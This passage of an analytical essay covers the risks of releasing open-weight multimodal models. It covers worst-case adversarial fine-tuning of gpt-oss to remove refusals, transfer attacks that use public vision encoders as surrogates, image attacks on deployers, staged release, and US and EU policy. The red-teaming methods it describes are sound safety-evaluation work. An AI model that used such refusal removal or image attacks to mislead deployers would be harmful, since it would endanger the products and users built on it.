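If 2,000 products each receive 10 hostile pictures a year, and the release lowers the attack success rate from 90 to 60 percent (invented numbers), it prevents 6,000 successful attacks a year. Publishing a hardened encoder such as FARE can therefore have negative marginal risk for products that would otherwise use CLIP. If those products would otherwise have used private encoders, the success rate without the release, a₀, would be lower, and the release might do harm.

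The formula leaves out the added danger of many products sharing one weakness and the risk to products that never adopt the encoder. Attackers can use any public encoder as a surrogate for closed models, and their attacks transfer much better with several surrogates than with one (the problem of the eight releases). Another encoder probably adds less now that dozens are public. A developer could measure how much it adds before release by running the best known transfer attack with and without the new encoder among its surrogates.

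A developer can't know in advance how many products will adopt its encoder, but it can measure a₁ with a white-box attack and publish the result alongside a₁ for CLIP or SigLIP.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its text model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Earlier assessments had mostly measured how often the released version of a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to how the model behaves after someone retrains it.

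They imagined a skilled adversary who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. To play this adversary, they rewarded the model for complying until it refused almost nothing. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with three open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level.

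In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. It was generally the most capable open-weight model tested on biology. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

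Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, so the comparison probably overstates its lead over the other open-weight models, which errs on the side of caution. But other limitations could have led them to underestimate the danger. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They warn that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk without any clear jump, and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

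OpenAI asked outside organisations to review the method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes its task as narrow. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it could recommend only changes that were feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table shows eight.

The main disagreement was over the "High" level. METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much more capable the next release could be before it reaches that level. The review also left out actors with more resources than the adversary OpenAI assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result. METR's account is not fully independent, because a nondisclosure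 agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve it, and METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab asked whether releasing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It considers an answer of "no" necessary but not sufficient for release, so it also asked whether Inkling's multimodality, ease of customisation or accessibility could make a harmful ability easier to use. Multimodality could do this because a person who can't name a piece of laboratory equipment can photograph it instead.

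The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations test the model before release, and retrained it to bring out its worst abilities. One internal test paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The harmless prompts show whether the model refuses too much, for example by rejecting every picture of a chemical. The outside organisations looked for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and signs that the model might escape human control.

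Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's internal results were in line with those of other open-weight models. This comparison is better evidence about marginal risk than about whether images make harm easier. If they do so with every current open-weight model, Inkling could match the others and still have that weakness. A direct test would give the same model the same harmful task with and without the image.

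The *Inkling Model Card* publishes safety scores that don't distinguish between text, images and sound. On the adversarial half of FORTRESS, where a higher score is safer, Inkling scored 78.0 percent, the highest of the open-weight models listed, compared with 54.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 36.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But that score is for the published version, whose refusals a malicious operator can remove. The card also mentions tests on versions with suppressed refusals, which are more relevant to a release decision, but gives no figures.

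Both companies compared their model with existing open-weight models, but not with the same ones. Wallace and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, while Inkling's card uses the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6. Each conclusion may be correct for its date, but together they don't show how much risk open-weight models added in the eleven months between them. Testing gpt-oss alongside Inkling would have provided a common baseline.

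The card reports no test with adversarially altered images and no estimate of harm to products built on Inkling. Its multimodal safety tests cover users who make harmful requests, so they don't show how easily an outsider's image could mislead an honest deployer. Altered images were not an issue for gpt-oss, which accepts only text.

### What each level of access reveals

A developer unsure about a model can widen access in steps. Thinking Machines suggests monitored APIs, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds sandboxes, where people experiment with a model without getting its weights, and downloads for approved researchers.

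| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored API | send inputs, read answers | block users, change the model | effects of retraining, white-box attacks |
| Hosted fine-tuning | retrain a copy on the developer's servers | check the training data, withdraw the copy | white-box attacks |
| Sandbox | run approved experiments | log and stop them | uses nobody thought to test |
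| Verified download | everything, if approved | enforce a contract | misuse by people outside the group |
| Some components public | study and alter those components | change or withdraw the rest | attacks on the complete model |
| Full release | everything | publish warnings and a better version | nothing, but discoveries come too late to prevent release |

The benefit of a restricted stage is that it can expose a danger before the irreversible step. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability the developer missed, and that a month of restricted access would reveal such an ability 60 percent of the time (invented numbers). If the month passes without a finding, the chance falls to

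0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1 percent.

A staged release has to allow the kind of attack the developer is worried about. Customers of an ordinary API can't compute gradients, so months of API use may reveal little about how an encoder responds to white-box attacks. Before publishing an encoder, a developer could give the weights to a few researchers who specialise in such attacks, accepting some risk of a leak.

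Release stages can be short. Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 and published its weights on 30 July, after testing. The company argues that stages have to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Fifteen days is enough time to run a prepared set of tests, but probably not enough for outsiders to develop a new attack.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of the flexibility of open weights and lets the provider inspect what they do. It doesn't suit a hospital that wants to keep its scans in-house. Inspecting the training data is also an imperfect check. Özcan and colleagues note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards with harmless-looking changes.

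### Publishing some components

Solaiman and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of access separately for a system's weights, code and training data. A developer of a multimodal model could also decide separately whether to release the encoder and the language model. Defending against one of the two main adversaries would then require the opposite choices from defending against the other.

If the developer publishes the language model but keeps the encoder on its own server, outsiders cannot get the exact encoder. Deployers lose privacy because they have to send every picture to that server. The restriction does little to hinder a malicious operator, since anyone with enough skill can attach a public encoder and train a new projector, as the developers of many small multimodal models have done.

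If the developer publishes the encoder but keeps the language model private, a malicious operator doesn't get a model that can generate text. Researchers can harden the encoder, and other companies can build on it. But outsiders also get the component they need to attack the developer's own product. Such a release makes most sense when the encoder has already withstood strong white-box attacks or when the developer's product uses a different encoder.

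Withholding training data is more common, and it makes hidden backdoors harder to investigate. It doesn't stop anyone from running or retraining the model.

Cost also restricts access after a full release, at least for a time. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision cost at least $200,000. People can avoid that expense by renting processors or using a smaller derivative, so a developer shouldn't count high hardware costs as a lasting safeguard.

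### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate became more public on 24 July 2026 with Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories that day, CBS News later counted more than 70, and Microsoft listed more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories include Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that many independent researchers will find and repair more faults than a few companies could. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want protections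 tied to demonstrated harms and oppose premature restrictions.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic a few days later. He agrees about access, competition and control, says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models as a category, and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. He proposes mandatory safety tests only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. His other two proposals, on chip exports and large-scale copying of models through their outputs, concern competition with authoritarian states more than openness.

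One disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable model. Amodei doubts that defenders always do. He fears that in biology an attacker could quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deliver. The signatories' main example is cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. Both could be right about their own example, but with vision encoders, attackers are currently ahead.

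They also disagree about timing. Tying protections to demonstrated harm works well for products a company can recall, but thousands of people may already have copies of open weights by the time harm is demonstrated. Testing before release avoids this problem, but a test may miss a danger or block a harmless model. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump on AI policy, objects that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap American companies, because China would not adopt the same constraints. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and thinks China may cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

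Both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models, while Anthropic sells closed ones. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. That report doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's statement, because a company can seek restrictions on particular models without seeking to ban open weights.

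### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues would replace the choice between open and closed release with tiers in which openness increases with demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely available, while the most dangerous would go only to verified researchers, much as some medical databases restrict access to patient records. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might fit into no safe tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

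Özcan and colleagues base their case for common standards partly on a comparison from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 for potentially high risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did better on general benchmarks. One company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. But as they acknowledge, general benchmarks don't measure how much a model can help with weapons, so the example doesn't establish that R1 was equally dangerous.

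The same example shows the proposal's weakness, since a developer outside the scheme can ignore the tiers, and its release then lowers the marginal risk of other developers' releases. Verified downloads also rely on every recipient keeping the files safe. Contracts may not help much after a leak, as Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

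### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. Anthropic had restricted access to that model because it was so good at finding software flaws. Lambert pointed to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered comparable. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of serious change.

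A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published on 30 October, Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He admits that he should have defined "fine", and gives more credit to those who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, but still distinguishes hard work for technology companies from the failure of public infrastructure.

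He also cites an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, so finding the flaw is only one step towards harm.

The October disclosures are weak evidence for either side. Disclosing a flaw lets somebody repair it, and the number of disclosures doesn't show whether open or closed models found the flaws. Lambert's difficulty with the word "fine" also applies to OpenAI's unpublished thresholds. Unless people agree beforehand how much harm is too much, they can interpret the same events as disastrous or manageable.

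### Government policy in the United States

In a July 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. The agency judged open weights by their marginal risk and advised the government to collect evidence and be ready to act if the danger grew. The report was required by President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

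A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary programme in which companies submit advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August the White House told companies that open-weight models from Chinese rivals would be exempt from this review. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes the exemption as covering open models in general, "at least for now". Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the framework may remain private.

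The voluntary review covers models that a company can withdraw after release but exempts open-weight models, which it can't withdraw. One defence of the exemption is that open models are usually less capable, though CNN reports that experts think they trail by only months. Another is that a voluntary review could not have compelled Chinese developers to take part.

The government may still restrict open-weight models despite their exemption from review. The Decoder cites a report that the White House favoured bans on specific Chinese models over a general ban. The government also hasn't given open models special priority. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are missing from a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

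### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It waives only the first two duties for models under a free and open-source licence, provided the weights and information about the architecture and use are public.

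The waiver does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it, including with adversarial methods. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters would exceed this threshold after about 41 trillion tokens of training.

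A vision encoder would fall far below the compute threshold. One the size of Kimi K3's, with 401 million parameters, would have to be trained on more than 4 quadrillion image patches to reach it, or about 4 trillion pictures of 1,000 patches each. The number of products that reuse the encoder does not change this calculation. An encoder published separately may not count as a general-purpose model, because it generates no text, sound or images.

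The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. That documentation would be a natural place to publish an encoder's results under white-box attack.
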